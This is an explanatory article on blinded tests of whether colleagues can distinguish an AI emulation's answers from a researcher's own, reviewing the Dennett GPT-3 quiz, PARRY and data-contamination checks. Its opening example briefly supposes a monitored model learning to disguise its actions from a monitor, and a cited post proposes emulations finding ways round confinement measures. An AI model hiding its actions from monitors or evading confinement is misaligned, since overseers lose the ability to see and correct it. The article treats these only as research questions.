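# Can colleagues tell an AI emulation's technical answers from the researcher's own? Designing and reading a blinded test

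## What is this test, and where does it come from?

An AI emulation of a researcher is a model trained or prompted to answer questions as that researcher would. A blinded test checks whether colleagues who know the researcher's work can tell the researcher's answers from the model's when neither is labeled. The idea comes from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, but here the machine has to pass for a particular person to that person's colleagues.

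In one trial, a researcher who studies the oversight of AI systems might receive a question she has never answered in print. If a company trains one model to flag dangerous actions by another, and both start from the same pretrained network, which failure should it look for first? She and the emulation each write a paragraph in reply, and a colleague of six years sees the two answers on a page, marked A and B. Answer A is a proposal to check whether the two models miss the same things, with a sketch of an experiment on a few hundred past errors. Answer B is a warning that the watched model could learn to disguise its actions, with a proposal to train it to try. Both are sensible, but the colleague has to say which one she wrote. He picks A because she tends to start with whatever experiment she can finish in a week. One verdict means little, since a random guess would be right half the time,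 so the test consists of many verdicts from different colleagues on different questions.

### The procedure

The target researcher is the person the model imitates, and she supplies the genuine answers. A judge sees the unlabelled answers and says which are hers. Blinding means hiding the source of each answer from the judges, including indirect clues such as layout. In a forced choice, the judge must pick the genuine answer from two or more shown together, and "can't tell" is not an option. Detection accuracy is the share of trials that judges get right. The chance rate is the accuracy that guessing would produce, which is 50% with two answers and 20% with five.

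A full run with pairs of answers has nine steps.

1. Freeze the emulation. Fix the model version, the prompt, the documents it can search and the sampling settings, and change none of them afterwards. Otherwise its builders could tune it to the coming questions, perhaps without meaning to.
2. Have someone who does not work on the emulation write new technical questions, ones that the target researcher has not answered in any text the model could have learned from.
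3. Ask the target researcher to answer each question in writing, alone, without AI help and within a stated length.
4. Put the same questions to the emulation with the same length limit. Decide beforehand which output counts (the first, say), so that nobody picks the most convincing of twenty.
5. Bring all the answers into one plain format, with the same rule on spelling and layout for both sources.
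6. Shuffle the order within each pair, and leave the key with someone who has no contact with the judges.
7. Show the pairs to each judge separately. The judge makes a forced choice on every pair, says how sure they are, writes down the reason, and hears nothing about right or wrong until the end.
8. Lock the verdicts, open the key, and compare detection accuracy with the chance rate, using an analysis that the experimenters wrote down before the first judge began.
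9. Tell the judges and the target researcher which answers came from where.

If detection accuracy turns out not to be statistically distinguishable from the chance rate, the test has given a null result.

With fixed written answers, the target researcher answers once, any number of colleagues can judge the same material, and typing delays can't reveal who answered. But judges can't ask follow-up questions, which may matter a good deal. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), 109 students read transcripts of earlier conversations in which a live interrogator had tried to work out whether the other party was a person or a program. The interrogators had been right 64.8% of the time, while the students were right 48.6% of the time. The loss of live questioning may not explain the whole gap, because the interrogators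 came from social media and the students from a university's psychology department. The students also grew more accurate as they went along, even without feedback. A judge who reads thirty answers from one emulation could likewise learn its habits, so the experimenters should look at early and late trials separately.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

When a judge picks the emulation's answer, it is easy to misdescribe the judge's mistake. Suppose the emulation wrote answer B in the trial above. The answer might seem human, so that no reader would suspect a machine. It might seem to be the researcher's. It might state her view, meaning that she would say the same if asked. And it might be correct, meaning that disguised actions really are the failure to look for first.

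Any of these can hold without the others. A good doctoral student could write a correct, obviously human answer that no colleague would mistake for the researcher's. The emulation could state her view exactly, but in prose so unlike hers that every judge spots it. Detection accuracy would then be 100%, even though the emulation would still be a good guide to what she thinks. It could also reproduce her favourite phrases and her preference for cheap experiments while recommending something she gave up on years ago. And because she is sometimes wrong, a perfectly faithful emulation would sometimes give incorrect answers.

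The forced choice mainly tests whether an answer seems to be the researcher's, and only in comparison with the answer beside it. It also gives some evidence about whether the answer matches her views, because a judge who knows them will notice a contradiction. The strength of that evidence depends on what the judge knows and on whether the researcher has a settled opinion on anything the question involves. Showing her the emulation's answer and asking whether she agrees with it is a more direct check. Correctness needs a separate assessment that ignores authorship, since colleagues who cannot tell two answers apart may also fail to notice that both are wrong.

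### Why anyone would emulate a researcher

Some of the most ambitious reasons come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Project “MIRI as a Service”*, a forum post from the first months after ChatGPT's release, takes its name from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group. It begins with the idea that copying the minds of productive alignment researchers and running thousands of them at high speed might solve alignment within years. Nobody can do that, so the post proposes an easier substitute: collecting everything a person has written, fine-tuning the best available language model on it (continuing the model's training on those texts), and repeating the process when a better model appears. The suggested uses include finding ways round a set of confinement measures, criticising a research roadmap, and telling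 a hopeful newcomer how their solution to alignment could go wrong. As a first step, the post offers a long ChatGPT prompt describing a top expert with certain opinions and a background in security. This would produce an imitation of a type of researcher, not an emulation in the sense used here.

A later post, *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes a hypothetical future with teams of hundreds of virtual researchers and a digital version of Yudkowsky, a well-known alignment researcher, running clever tests on each new model. It treats the replica as fairly easy to make, saying that a leading model given the person's writings and a good prompt "starts thinking like the person". A blinded test could partly check that claim. One commenter on the MIRI proposal asked for a similar check, in which the emulation and the researcher answer the same questions and the researcher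 then rates the model as a substitute on several dimensions. This would help show whether the answers state the researcher's view, but it involves neither colleagues nor blinding.

Other people want an emulation of themselves. *Guardian Angel*, an essay on personal AI assistants, describes a system that learns to produce its owner's outputs "but with higher quality". Improving such an assistant might make it do worse in a detection test, because colleagues would notice that its answers were better than its owner's.

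The test is best suited to deciding whether an emulation can stand in for this researcher when people want her answer in particular. Colleagues might consult it while she is on leave, or a laboratory might send it a safety plan because she is the critic its staff would normally call. If well-informed judges pick out the emulation nine times in ten, and the reasons they write down concern substance, nobody should present its output as what she would have said. A laboratory that wants good criticism from any source has little use for detection accuracy and would do better to have experts score the criticisms.

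### From Turing's game to Feigenbaum's

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) first describes a game played only by people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asks what would happen if a machine took the man's part, and whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. The machine's score can therefore be compared with a human score, which is how often the man fools the interrogator.

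Later readers often replaced this comparison with a fixed pass mark. They took it from a separate passage, in which Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He did not offer this prediction as a definition of success. Turing's original test is also closer to the emulation test than the popular version, in which a judge tries to tell a human from a machine. In the original, the man and the machine each imitate a woman, and the judge tries to identify the woman. If a particular researcher takes the woman's place, the man's role goes to a human impersonator who knows the researcher and answers in her style.

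The first well-known experiment of this kind used psychiatrists as judges. In the early 1970s Kenneth Colby's group at Stanford built PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. It classified each of the interviewer's remarks as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, adjusted variables for fear, anger and mistrust, and chose a reply from prepared lists. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...*, had eight psychiatrists each interview PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without telling them that one interviewee was a program. They then mailed paired transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which was the patient. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Of 67 computer scientists who answered the same question, 32 were right. Both results are about what guessing would give, but with 41 replies the 95% confidence interval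 runs from roughly 36% to 66%, so the psychiatrists could still have had a fair amount of real skill.

Colby himself came to distrust PARRY's result. His draft chapter *Validation* (1974) reports a follow-up with a version of the program that chose its replies at random from PARRY's usual stock, whatever the interviewer had said. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with a real patient's, 34 were right. Because this version had passed too, Colby concluded that the test was weak. One plausible reason is that psychiatrists expect disconnected answers from disturbed patients, so a reply that makes no sense does not point to a machine.

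Colby learned more by asking judges to rate the replies on specific dimensions. Their ratings of PARRY differed clearly from their ratings of the patients, including higher scores for failing to understand language, thought disorder and bizarreness, and lower scores for delusions. The random version scored even higher on the first three. Judges could therefore perceive differences that the either/or question had not revealed. This is a reason for an emulation test to collect ratings and written reasons alongside the forced choice, and to include a deliberately bad emulation that competent judges should catch. Colby and Hilf also conceded that PARRY would fail if judges who knew both psychiatry and computing could conduct the interviews themselves.

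PARRY imitated a kind of patient, and its judges needed no technical knowledge of what the patient was talking about. *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003) proposed a scientific version of the game, meant to test the quality of a machine's thinking rather than the breadth of its small talk. A computer and a member of the US National Academy are the two players in each of three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. Another member from the same field poses problems and asks for explanations, as one would with a colleague, and tries to say which player is the computer. The machine meets the challenge if one of the three judges cannot choose reliably. Feigenbaum allowed repeated rounds with new pairs of scientists to improve the statistics. The paper reports no trial, and it does not specify how many rounds to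 run or how close to chance "not reliably" has to be.

Feigenbaum's version has the right sort of judges and questions for an emulation test, but the machine has to pass for some elite astrophysicist rather than a particular one. He also noticed that judges could easily pick out a machine far beyond human ability because its answers would be better than a human's, including sound theories that no human had yet reached.

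### Has anyone run it on a working scientist?

Nobody appears to have published a test in which colleagues judge unlabelled answers to new technical questions, some written by a working scientist or engineer and some by an AI emulation of that person. Several recent studies include parts of this design. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes a system that models individual working scientists from their papers, aiming to capture how they reason as well as what they know. It keeps separate records of what each person wrote and how their interests shifted over the years, along with a map of the concepts they habitually connect. The paper uses a task called AuthorQA to assess how well the system reproduces each scientist's style of reasoning. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), reviewers tried to tell AI-written research proposals from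 human ones. The proposals were technical, but the AI was not imitating a particular person, so the study concerns only whether a proposal seems human.

The closest precedent with judges who knew the target personally is *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026). Its system imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages, and 20 friends and colleagues chatted with both the author and the system. They picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, a result that can't be distinguished from guessing with so few rounds. The experimenters chose imaginary emergencies as topics, such as a baby elephant stranded on the roof of a skyscraper, so as not to favour any participant's special knowledge. The closest precedent with expert judges and questions within the target's own expertise is an experiment on the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

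## What did the closest precedent, the Dennett experiment, find?

In 2022 Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained a language model on the writing of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his permission, and asked experts on his work to pick out his answers from the model's. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reported that the experts chose correctly from five answers 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The experimenters had predicted that the experts would do much better.

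### How the experimenters built the quiz

Before working on Dennett, the group had trained GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, on the works of Immanuel Kant and on Schwitzgebel's blog, according to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* (2022). Dennett appealed to Strasser partly because, unlike Kant, he could tell them what he thought of the results. In March 2022 they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, most of his philosophical writing.

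Dennett first wrote a sincere, paragraph-long answer to each of ten questions, on subjects such as free will, God, whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain, and what he valued in the work of the philosopher David Chalmers. The experimenters then put the same questions to the model. They formatted each prompt as an interview, with the question after "Interviewer" and a blank after Dennett's name for the model to fill.

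Schwitzgebel first announced the findings in a blog post, *Results* (2022), which also explains how the group selected outputs. For an 80-word answer from Dennett, for example, they cut the model's text at the first full stop after 75 words. They rejected any output that ended too early, and any that contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", because it had probably run on into the next interview question or begun to discuss Dennett from the outside. They kept the first four acceptable answers to each question, regardless of how good they seemed. The rules excluded about a third of the outputs, so the 40 accepted answers must have taken around 60 attempts.

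The editing was just as mechanical. The experimenters turned curly quotation marks into straight ones and single ones into double ones, made all the dashes the same, and changed nothing else. Schwitzgebel later found that he had miscounted the length of three of the 40 answers. Two were too long and one was two words too short. He reported that leaving out the three affected questions would not have made a material difference.

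Judges saw the five answers to a question in random order and had to say which was Dennett's. They then rated all five on a scale from 1, "not at all like what Dennett might say", to 5, "exactly like what Dennett might say".

### How each group scored

Dennett and Strasser nominated the 25 experts and contacted them directly. Another 302 people took the same quiz through a link on Schwitzgebel's blog, where *The Computerized Philosopher* (2022) had described the experiment. This group was much more specialized than a general audience, since 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett.

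The last group consisted of 98 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Since most had probably never read Dennett, they had a different task. The researchers told them that a well-known philosopher had written one of the answers and that a program trained on his works had produced the rest. They answered five questions instead of ten, with a one-dollar bonus for getting at least three right.

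| Group | Judges | Average score | Accuracy | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 5.1 out of 10 | 51% | 20% |
| Blog readers | 302 | 4.8 out of 10 | 48% | 20% |
| Prolific participants | 98 | 1.2 out of 5 | 24% | 20% |

The Prolific participants did not score significantly above chance. The blog readers scored within three points of the experts, which suggests that general training in philosophy and some acquaintance with Dennett were enough to do nearly as well as them. Deeper knowledge of him may still help, since the blog readers chose to take the quiz and may have been unusually keen or good at it.

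Schwitzgebel and Strasser had predicted that the experts would get at least 80% right on average. Of the 25 experts, one answered nine of the ten questions correctly and nobody got all ten. Most scored between three and eight, and anyone who scored exactly eight would also have reached 80%. Five experts answered the hardest question correctly and 20 answered the easiest correctly, so even on the easiest question they only just reached the predicted average.

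Experts also rated Dennett's own answers as more like him than the model's. The model's answers averaged 2.3, a little above the point on the scale labelled "a little like what Dennett might say", while Dennett's averaged 3.5 in the blog post and 3.73 in the published paper. These ratings are not independent evidence of detection, because each judge gave them right after making a choice, and someone who has just picked an answer as Dennett's is unlikely to call it unlike him. More interestingly, even experts who knew Dennett's views and writing style found his real answers only moderately typical of him, rating them on average below 4, "a lot like what Dennett might say".

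One of the free-will answers may show why. The question was whether human beings have free will, and what kinds of freedom are worth having. Dennett replied that anyone who asks such a question can look for reasons and weigh them, and so already has a freedom they would hate to lose. He added that a person who lost it would have to be institutionalised. Eleven of the 25 experts chose a model answer that called the question huge and complex and started to list types of freedom, beginning with not being physically constrained. That is a standard opening for compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if every event has earlier causes, and Dennett was a famous compatibilist. One reader of the blog post suggested that experts knew Dennett mainly from books and papers, where he would not have been so quippy. If so, some of their errors came from judging short replies by the style of the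 texts they had studied.

### Why half right is a finding of detection

The experts chose Dennett's answer from among five in 51% of trials, while an average model answer attracted about 12%. They averaged five right out of ten, whereas experts who could see no difference between Dennett and the model would have averaged about two. A score of 51% would be about what guessing gives with only two answers to choose from, as the psychiatrists judging PARRY had.

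On two of the ten questions, more experts chose a single model answer than chose Dennett's. One question was about free will. The other asked whether a robot could have beliefs, and Dennett's reply to it conflicted with a position he had held for most of his career. On the remaining eight questions, no model answer got more votes than his.

It is less clear how the experts managed this. Some of the model's answers were poor, and ruling those out would have improved an expert's odds. An expert who always rejected three of the four model answers as bad philosophy, then guessed between the fourth and Dennett's, would be right half the time without ever recognising Dennett. There are signs that something like this happened. On the robot question, two of the model's answers received one vote between them. On free will, one model answer wrongly described Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* as due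 out the next year, when it had come out in 2003.

How the experts detected the model matters to anyone who wants to improve an emulation. If they mostly did it by spotting weak answers, a better filter would remove much of their advantage. A commenter on *Results* guessed that experts would barely have beaten chance if another expert had first selected the best quarter of the outputs. Schwitzgebel agreed that accuracy would probably have fallen, but doubted that it would have reached chance. The published results cannot settle this, since nobody ran the quiz on hand-picked answers.

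Detection also doesn't show that the model got Dennett's opinions wrong. Dennett told Vice that most of the machine's answers were pretty good, that a few were nonsense or plainly misunderstood him, and that a few of the best "say something I would sign on to without further ado". In *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), Schwitzgebel thought that the model had captured Dennett's content better than his style and lacked his wit. But Dennett gave Vice a general impression rather than judging each of the 40 answers, and he knew which ones were the machine's.

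### How far to trust the design

The most valuable part of the design is probably the rule for accepting answers, because readers can see how each answer got into the quiz and roughly how many were rejected. It also helped that Dennett finished his answers before the model produced any, so he could not write to distinguish himself from particular outputs, and that the experimenters had a numerical prediction that the results could contradict. They also checked whether the model was reciting Dennett, and *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022) reports very little overlap with the training texts. Using three groups of judges was useful because the low scores on Prolific make it unlikely that the real answer stood out for a reason anybody could have spotted, such as its punctuation.

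Some of the controls had side effects. Cutting the model's text at a full stop kept the lengths similar, but Dennett's answers ended where he chose, sometimes on a joke, while the model's ended wherever the word count ran out. The free-will answer that fooled eleven experts had reached only the first item on its list. The experimenters also discarded a third of the outputs, so the 51% describes the model with its filter. Someone using the raw model would have seen failures that the judges didn't, although a builder could easily add the same filter to a working system.

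The bigger problem is how little the experiment sampled. It had one target, who was unusually favourable because few researchers have written 15 books for a model to learn from. It used ten questions, and accuracy ranged from 20% to 80% across them, so another ten on the same subjects could have changed the average considerably. Dennett had been publishing on all the subjects for decades, so the model rarely had to work out what he would say about something unfamiliar. An emulation of a working scientist would have to do that whenever a colleague brought it a new problem.

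The result is harder to generalise because Dennett or Strasser nominated the experts. This was a practical way to find people who knew the work, but we can't tell from it how another 25 specialists would have done, or whether these ones knew Dennett personally or only through his work. The experts also couldn't ask follow-up questions. Schwitzgebel insisted that the quiz was not a Turing test and had "no doubt" that experts would soon have caught the model in a longer conversation.

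Dennett's own answers may also have been atypical, because he knew they would appear next to a machine's. Another commenter, P.D. Magnus, wondered whether he would have answered differently in an ordinary interview, and Schwitzgebel accepted that the knowledge might have influenced him. A target may exaggerate his mannerisms because he wants to be recognised, or play them down because he is enjoying the game. The data don't show whether Dennett did either.

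### Newer models

GPT-3 is several generations out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a successor. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how language models are changing research, still relies on GPT-3 and Dennett when it discusses whether a model can write like a professional philosopher. Bhavya Sharma, one of Schwitzgebel's students, has built a replica of Schwitzgebel called e-Schwitz. *DigiDan's "Mistake"* describes Sharma's argument that such replicas must give up some fidelity to a person's existing texts to say anything new, but it reports no test of whether colleagues can tell e-Schwitz from Schwitzgebel.

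The nearest thing to a follow-up is an informal 2026 survey by the political commentator Richard Hanania, described in his article *Can AI Replace Me Already?* He wrote two short opinion pieces and had Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT each write a version of both. He used the first output each time, without edits, and asked his followers on X and Substack which of the three texts was his. Of 613 respondents, 67% correctly identified his piece on a Senate primary in Maine, and 47% of 592 identified his piece on housing policy, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Regular readers did no better than other people.

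Hanania concluded that his fans could barely tell his work from Claude's. The results for the housing piece partly support this. Only 16% of respondents mistook ChatGPT's version for his, but 38% mistook Claude's, so among those who chose either Hanania or Claude, about 55% chose Hanania, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. On the Maine piece, however, his text got more than three times as many votes as Claude's, and two articles are too few to say which result is more typical.

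Hanania's survey also made the imitation much easier in one respect. His prompts told the models what to argue, which comparisons to draw and what to conclude, so the readers were mostly judging whether a machine could put his opinions into his prose. GPT-3 received only a question and had to supply the opinion too. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how a current model would do on Dennett's quiz. A direct test could give the ten questions to a newer model and reuse Dennett's 2022 answers, but the quiz and its key have been online since July 2022, so the new model might have read them.

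## How can the questions be made new to the model?

A question reveals little about an emulation if the model has already read the researcher's answer. The Dennett quiz had this weakness, because he had long written about all its subjects.

### Three grades of novelty

A question is newer the more thinking it leaves for someone who has read everything the researcher wrote. An *unanswered* question has no answer in any text the model learned from, but a careful reader could work one out from her stated positions. An *unsettled* question is one to which her stated positions do not directly imply an answer, either because they don't cover the case or because they support different answers. A *new-result* question requires her to reason about a finding she had not seen before the test.

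The researcher in the opening example studies monitors, which are models that flag dangerous actions by other models. Suppose she has argued in print that companies should test a monitor on mistakes the watched model really made, not on invented ones, and that a test on fewer than a hundred mistakes is almost worthless. An outside author could then write one question at each grade.

| Grade | Question |
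|---|---|
| Unanswered | A company wants to test its monitor on 500 dangerous actions that contractors made up. Is this a good plan? |
| Unsettled | A new model has made only 12 dangerous mistakes so far. Should the company test its monitor on those, or on 500 invented ones? |
| New-result | In an unpublished experiment, monitors trained on real mistakes caught fewer new mistakes than monitors trained on invented ones. What explanation would you test first? |

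Anyone who has read her papers can predict that she will object to the contractors' 500 actions. The 12 mistakes force her to choose between two of her principles, and her papers don't show which one she would give up. The unpublished experiment seems to count against her advice. She might suspect a flaw in the experiment, change her mind, or ask who invented the mistakes.

A single talk can lower a question's grade. If she discussed small test sets on a podcast last year and the transcript is online, the model's training data may already include her view of the 12 mistakes. Some published tests of simulated scientists do not reach even the lowest grade. One task in *MirrorMind*, whose test covers 200 scientists, is to say whether a scientist has worked on a given concept, which can be answered from a list of their publications.

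### How familiar material inflates the score

An emulation can produce a convincing answer by recalling what the researcher wrote or by working out what she would think. Judges who see only the answer may not be able to tell which it did. An emulation that depends on recall will seem skilful on old questions but fail when a colleague brings it a new problem.

In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much familiar material helps. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and set aside each person's most recent topic. Models had to reconstruct the reasoning in the introductions to papers on that topic. Some models first read the researcher's earlier work on other subjects, some read the researcher's papers on the new topic, and some saw the real reasoning. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5 for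 consistency with the researcher's habits of thought, such as the assumptions they start from and the approaches they avoid.

Giving the model papers on the new topic raised these scores by an average of 0.33 points over giving it earlier work on other subjects. Showing it the real reasoning raised them further. Part of the first gain may be legitimate, since recent papers also show what the researcher currently thinks. But a test that allowed this overlap between the model's material and the questions would make the same model look like a better emulation.

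Three doctoral students also read samples of the output. When GPT-5.1 had only the earlier work, they classed 60% of its attempts as either simple imitation of old research or unrelated to the researcher's thinking, and saw a successful transfer of the researcher's way of thinking in only 2%. When it had papers on the new topic, those figures were 29% and 4%. The students agreed with one another only moderately well.

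The overlapping text can come from the personal corpus or the base model. The personal corpus is the researcher's writing that the builders train the emulation on or let it search. The base model is the general model underneath, whose training data may include the same papers, along with interviews and other people's accounts of her views. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that large models retain long passages of published books and that fine-tuning can make the models reproduce them, even when the fine-tuning texts are by somebody else. Leaving a paper out of the personal corpus therefore doesn't guarantee that the emulation wasn't trained on it.

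### Keeping the answers out of reach

Outside authors write the questions after the builders have frozen the emulation, so the questions cannot be in its training data. These authors need to know the field and the researcher's publications well enough to judge how new a question is. The researcher shouldn't write the questions herself, because she would naturally choose problems she had already thought about and perhaps discussed in public.

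The best material is recent or unpublished research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) used such research to test whether AI systems could solve research-level mathematics problems. Eleven mathematicians assembled ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had solved all ten but had never shared the answers online, in a talk or in any other public forum. They released the questions with encrypted answers and published the solutions about a week later.

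The project also shows how hard it is to keep a question private. The mathematicians tried about 20 candidate questions on commercial models, partly to check for existing answers they had missed. They switched off data sharing, but understood that Google would still keep the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30. People writing questions for an emulation test could screen them the same way with a general model. They should not use the emulation itself, because they might then keep the questions it handled especially well or badly.

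*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes how the project became a formal comparison of four AI systems. According to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), experts refereed the solutions, and the models were publicly accessible as of 28 May 2026. An emulation test should also publish the date its model was frozen, the base model's training cut-off, and the date of the research behind each question, so that readers can check whether the model or the research came first.

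Abouzaid and colleagues estimated that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year. An emulation test can use more problems because it needs only the researcher's reaction, so the problems don't need known solutions. For example, it could use a colleague's puzzling result from last week, if the colleague is willing to share it.

The researcher and the emulation also need the same access to search. An emulation that can browse the web may find a paper that the researcher hasn't read, or something she posted about the question after answering it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examined how often AI agents can look up benchmark answers during a test. In one medical benchmark, the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions were online. The paper recommends isolated test environments, private questions and complete logs of what the agent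 searched for and read. The mathematicians in *First Proof* could allow unrestricted searching because the answers were not online. For an emulation test, it is probably simpler to give both the same short packet of documents and switch off search.

The researcher should answer first, as Dennett did, and keep her answers offline until the emulation has finished. She should avoid discussing the questions with colleagues who might later act as judges. Once she has answered, she can report whether she had seen any of the results before, which nobody else can know for certain.

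### What overlap checks miss

Even careful question writers can overlook an old interview, so someone should also search for overlap. Schwitzgebel and colleagues added Dennett's works to the texts searched by Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, and then ran their model's answers through it. Turnitin reported 5% similarity to everything it searched but flagged no passage as similar to the works used for fine-tuning.

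Turnitin does not disclose its method, so the experimenters also ran their own search for strings of six or more words that occurred both in the model's answers (3,240 words) and in about two million words of training text. They found 21 such strings. The longest was "in my new book intuition pumps and other tools for thinking", and most of the others were stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of". Several were overlapping pieces of the same phrase.

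For comparison, they ran the same search on Dennett's own 745 words. His answers contained 18 different five-word strings that also appeared in the training text, while the model's contained 124. Allowing for length, the model reused his phrases about 1.6 times as often as he did. This suggests it slightly overused his habitual phrasing, but it wasn't reciting long passages.

The checks provide much less evidence about whether the model's ideas were new. None of the 21 strings comes from the free-will answer that fooled eleven experts, even though that answer made a standard point. A word search will miss a reworded old argument, or an opinion that the base model learned from someone else's summary of the researcher's work.

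Recent work on benchmarks gives an idea of how much word searches miss. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates" of test questions. A training example is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve a test question, however different the wording. They found duplicates for every problem in one set of programming exercises and for 76% of the problems in another. They then tried the filters that AI developers use to keep test questions out of training data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

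Training on duplicates of some test questions also improved accuracy on the others. When the group trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark, the model's accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. At a more realistic rate of duplication, three models gained 10 to 11 points on the half left out of training. But reworded versions of a set of logic puzzles barely helped, and training on texts that were similar to the test questions but did not duplicate them produced no clear gain.

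An emulation might benefit in the same way from a newly worded question that calls for a judgement the researcher has made many times in print. The size of the benefit may differ, because benchmark questions have correct answers and a researcher's reactions often don't follow a fixed rule.

Builders have the personal corpus, so they can search it for meaning as well as wording. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a small language model, used both kinds of search. It searched the pretraining data for shared five-word strings, giving more weight to rarer wording. For the fine-tuning data, it compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It counted a match as contamination only if the match had the same meaning as the test question and tested the same thing. In an emulation test, a person could read the closest passages in the corpus and decide whether any already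 answers the question.

The base model is harder to check because most developers don't publish its training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searches very large collections of web text for exact matches. It calls a question clean if less than 20% of its 50-character pieces turn up, and dirty if at least 80% do. A clean result shows only that the wording is new to that collection. *Excess Separability* (2026) discusses methods that don't need the data, including a test of whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. That test cannot work for questions that have never been in a published list.

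The best way to make a question new to the base model is probably to ask about a result that appeared after its training data ends. However, *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that fragments of solutions and records of discussions can remain after developers remove the test questions themselves. A researcher may also have said years ago what she would conclude if an experiment came out a certain way. If so, the training data may already contain her answer to a question about that experiment, even though the result is recent.

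### New questions are harder for the judges too

Judges recognise the researcher partly by her opinions. On a question she has never addressed, they know fewer of her opinions to compare the answers with, so detection accuracy may fall even if the emulation cannot predict what she would say.

*Individual Turing Test* (2026) shows how much it can matter whether judges know the person. Seven acquaintances of one person chose that person's real replies more often than any simulation's, but five strangers did not. The groups were tiny, but a colleague who faces a question about a new result is in a similar position to the strangers as far as the researcher's opinions are concerned, though he may still recognise her style.

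In the Dennett experiment, experts did poorly at identifying Dennett's answer to the robot question, even though the model got his answer wrong. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs. Only five of the 25 experts chose his answer, the number expected from guessing. Eleven chose a model answer which said that some existing robots already have beliefs.

*DigiDan's "Mistake"* explains that Dennett was famous for attributing beliefs to chess computers because this helps predict their moves, but became much more sceptical about AI late in his career. The experts and the model both relied on his older, better-known view. Dennett later told the experimenters that he wished he had added a sentence about chess computers, so some of the conflict may have arisen because his reply was short.

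New questions also expose the trade-off between fidelity and novelty that Bhavya Sharma, who built e-Schwitz, described. A perfectly faithful replica could only retrieve quotations, while one that strayed too far would give random or generic answers. Sharma compared this to a program that recommends restaurants, which should suggest new places similar to someone's favourites rather than only places they already visit or places picked at random. Users could adjust how far it strays from the familiar.

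An emulation that stays close to the researcher's papers could do well on unanswered questions but give no useful answers about a new result, so a test of only unanswered questions would favour caution. The builders should choose one setting before the authors write any questions and use it for every grade. They might also give more weight to the researcher's recent work, as a reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested. He thought this should be possible but warned that relying too heavily on a small amount of text could produce strange or unstable results.

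If a question is about a new result, the emulation also has to predict how that result would change the researcher's views. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked six models to predict how 391 people in the UK would revise their opinions after reading Reddit comments. When the models were given a person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no systematic bias, although the size of their errors on individuals varied considerably. Demographic and personality information did not consistently help, and the team concluded that the simulations were unreliable without realistic starting opinions.

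These were ordinary opinions, not technical judgements, but an emulation could fail on a new result for the same reason. It might reason much as the researcher does but start from a view she no longer holds. To check for this, the experimenters can ask her to write down her view of the subject before she reads the result.

### Reporting accuracy by grade

The experimenters should record each question's grade before the judges see the question. Two people who know the researcher's work can grade the questions separately and discuss any disagreements. If the researcher later says she had already seen a result or answered a question elsewhere, the experimenters should correct the grade before anyone opens the key.

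They should then report detection accuracy for each grade, so they need enough questions at each. With equal numbers of unanswered and new-result questions, an overall accuracy of 70% could come from 90% on the first group and 50% on the second. Someone who saw only the average might think the emulation was moderately convincing on everything.

If the judges are less accurate on new-result questions, the researcher can help explain why by reading the emulation's answers after the judging. If she agrees with most of them, the emulation may have anticipated her thinking, but if she rejects most of them, the judges probably didn't know her views well enough to notice the errors. Judges can also write down what they expect her to say before they see either answer. If their predictions for new-result questions are mostly wrong or blank, their low accuracy there is poor evidence that the emulation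 is good.

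## Who should judge the answers?

A judge can identify the researcher's own answer by knowing her, knowing her field, or recognising machine-written text. Few judges can do all three well, so the same detection accuracy can mean different things depending on who the judges were.

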